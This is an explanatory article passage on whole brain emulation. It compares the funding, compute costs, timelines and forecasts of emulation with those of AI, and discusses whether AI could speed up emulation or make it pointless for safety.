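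Spending on emulation itself is much smaller, probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. Schons thinks about $100 million would turn today's piecemeal research on insects and young fish into an industrial pipeline, so this first milestone alone would take several years of funding at the current rate. A much larger sum could not speed up progress proportionally, because laboratories need years to hire and train people.

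### AI without a copied brain

AI companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, thousands of times as much as emulation researchers do. Their language models hold conversations and write software. Schons notes that the models can finish a sentence as a person would and increasingly reproduce other human behaviour, although their architecture differs from the brain's. The 2026 memo, written with extensive use of one such model, Anthropic's Claude, for rough calculations and prose, forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The most advanced model of a whole animal is still a simulated worm that can follow a smell but cannot learn.

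Neuroscience gave AI the idea of a neural network, but much of what made today's models work came from mathematics, engineering and faster computers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that neuroscience now contributes so little to AI that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. If that is right, Bostrom's worry that emulation research would spill over into neuromorphic AI matters much less now than it did in 2014. The estimate depends on present methods continuing to improve. If they stalled, an insight from the brain could matter far more.

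Forecasters have largely stopped expecting emulation to arrive first. In 2011, a quarter of those who answered the question at the Oxford conference expected the first human-level machine to be an emulation. By October 2025, the 434 forecasters on Metaculus gave this a 1% chance. The Metaculus question, *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence?*, requires the emulated human to be functioning, lasting and sane. The 1% does not cover a future in which neither kind of machine exists before 2060, because the question then has no winner.

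Emulations would also struggle to compete on cost. According to the 2026 memo, one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips or their equivalent, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 an hour per chip, the middle estimate of 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run up to about five times faster than a person, so an hour of its work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. These estimates are for neurons modeled with five compartments each. The roadmap's level 5 model would need about 1.2 million of these chips, even after correcting the roadmap's unit error.

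How the cost of emulation compares with human wages depends on the date. If computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate it has since 2008, an hour of emulation that costs $40,000 in 2026 will cost about $26 in 2048, close to when Schons expects the first human emulation. This is probably too optimistic because memory prices have fallen more slowly than processing prices. Still, an emulation in the late 2040s could undercut a professional, as Hanson predicted. Undercutting AI would be harder, because AI would benefit from the same cheaper chips without having to reproduce the brain's biology.

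AI has not produced a copy of a particular mind, which is what emulation is meant to offer. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Better AI would make the diary simulation more convincing but would not add the missing memory.

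### Emulation as a result of advanced AI

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in the roadmap that powerful AI could speed up neuroscience. In that case, AI might arrive first and help produce emulation soon afterwards. Checking neuron tracings is the largest cost in the 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain, and it is also the work that AI could most easily take over.

How much this shortens the whole project depends on how much of the work AI can do faster. Let d be the share of the project's time that goes into digital work, and a the factor by which AI speeds up that work. The whole project then speeds up by:

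speed-up = 1 / ((1 − d) + d/a)

Schons's date of about 2048 is 22 years away. If 80% of that time is digital work and AI does it a hundred times faster, the project would take less than five years. If only half is digital, it would still take about 11 years, and speeding up the digital work further would hardly help. Both percentages are illustrations, since nobody has measured the share. AI could also save laboratory time by choosing better experiments and running more of them at once.

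Schons doubts that the gains will multiply. Emulation requires dozens of steps in sequence, and chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be handled. It also depends on expensive instruments, ethically sensitive work on human brains, and lab skills that take years to learn. New discoveries could make the task larger, for example if a model needed hundreds of kinds of molecular labels.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contains an estimate of how much time would remain if AGI removed every delay that was not physical:

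| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Laboratory-grown neurons take 1 to 3 months to mature |
| Emulate a mouse and test the result | 2–4 months | Each failed attempt costs weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

Each step depends on the one before, so the total is 7 to 20 months. The memo itself gives a very optimistic estimate of about six months, which assumes about $10 billion for equipment and success on the first attempt, and a realistic estimate of more than a year. Its summary gives a more cautious estimate of several years.

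The memo argues that even a superintelligent AI would probably have to cut up a brain to scan it. A brain has 170 trillion synapses, by the memo's figures, and each takes about 100 bits to describe. That comes to about two petabytes, spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in features as small as 15 nanometres. The best methods for imaging living brains are far too coarse or reach only about a millimetre deep, and no known signal could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it.

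Learning how synapses change over hours and days is the step most likely to overrun. Researchers would grow neurons, stimulate them, then fix them and read their molecular state. This destroys the neurons, so each would give only one measurement. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which is closer to the number needed. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all alter learning or emotion by acting on these molecular processes, so an emulated person might seem permanently drugged or insane if the rules for synaptic change were slightly wrong. Hanson feared the same result in 1994.

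AI can't eliminate the time needed to test for such faults. An emulation running at five times human speed needs more than ten weeks to live through a year and two years to live through a decade. A fault that appears only after several years of experience could go undetected in a test lasting a few months.

Someone would also have to be willing to pay for an emulation. If AGI already did intellectual work faster and more cheaply, companies would have little commercial reason to spend $10 billion on one. This may explain why the 49 forecasters on Metaculus' question *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* gave only a 1.5% chance in late 2024, although the memo's estimate would allow enough time. Their forecasts ranged from 0.1% to 30%.

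People who wanted emulation before AI for the sake of safety can't rely on AI to develop it, because the AI they feared would already exist. Emulations could still help if governments halted further AI development long enough for someone to build them. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle and a 10% chance that the world would then agree to such a halt, or 1% for both. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research before AGI would bring the first emulation forward by only about a week, because an AGI could soon do most of that work better.
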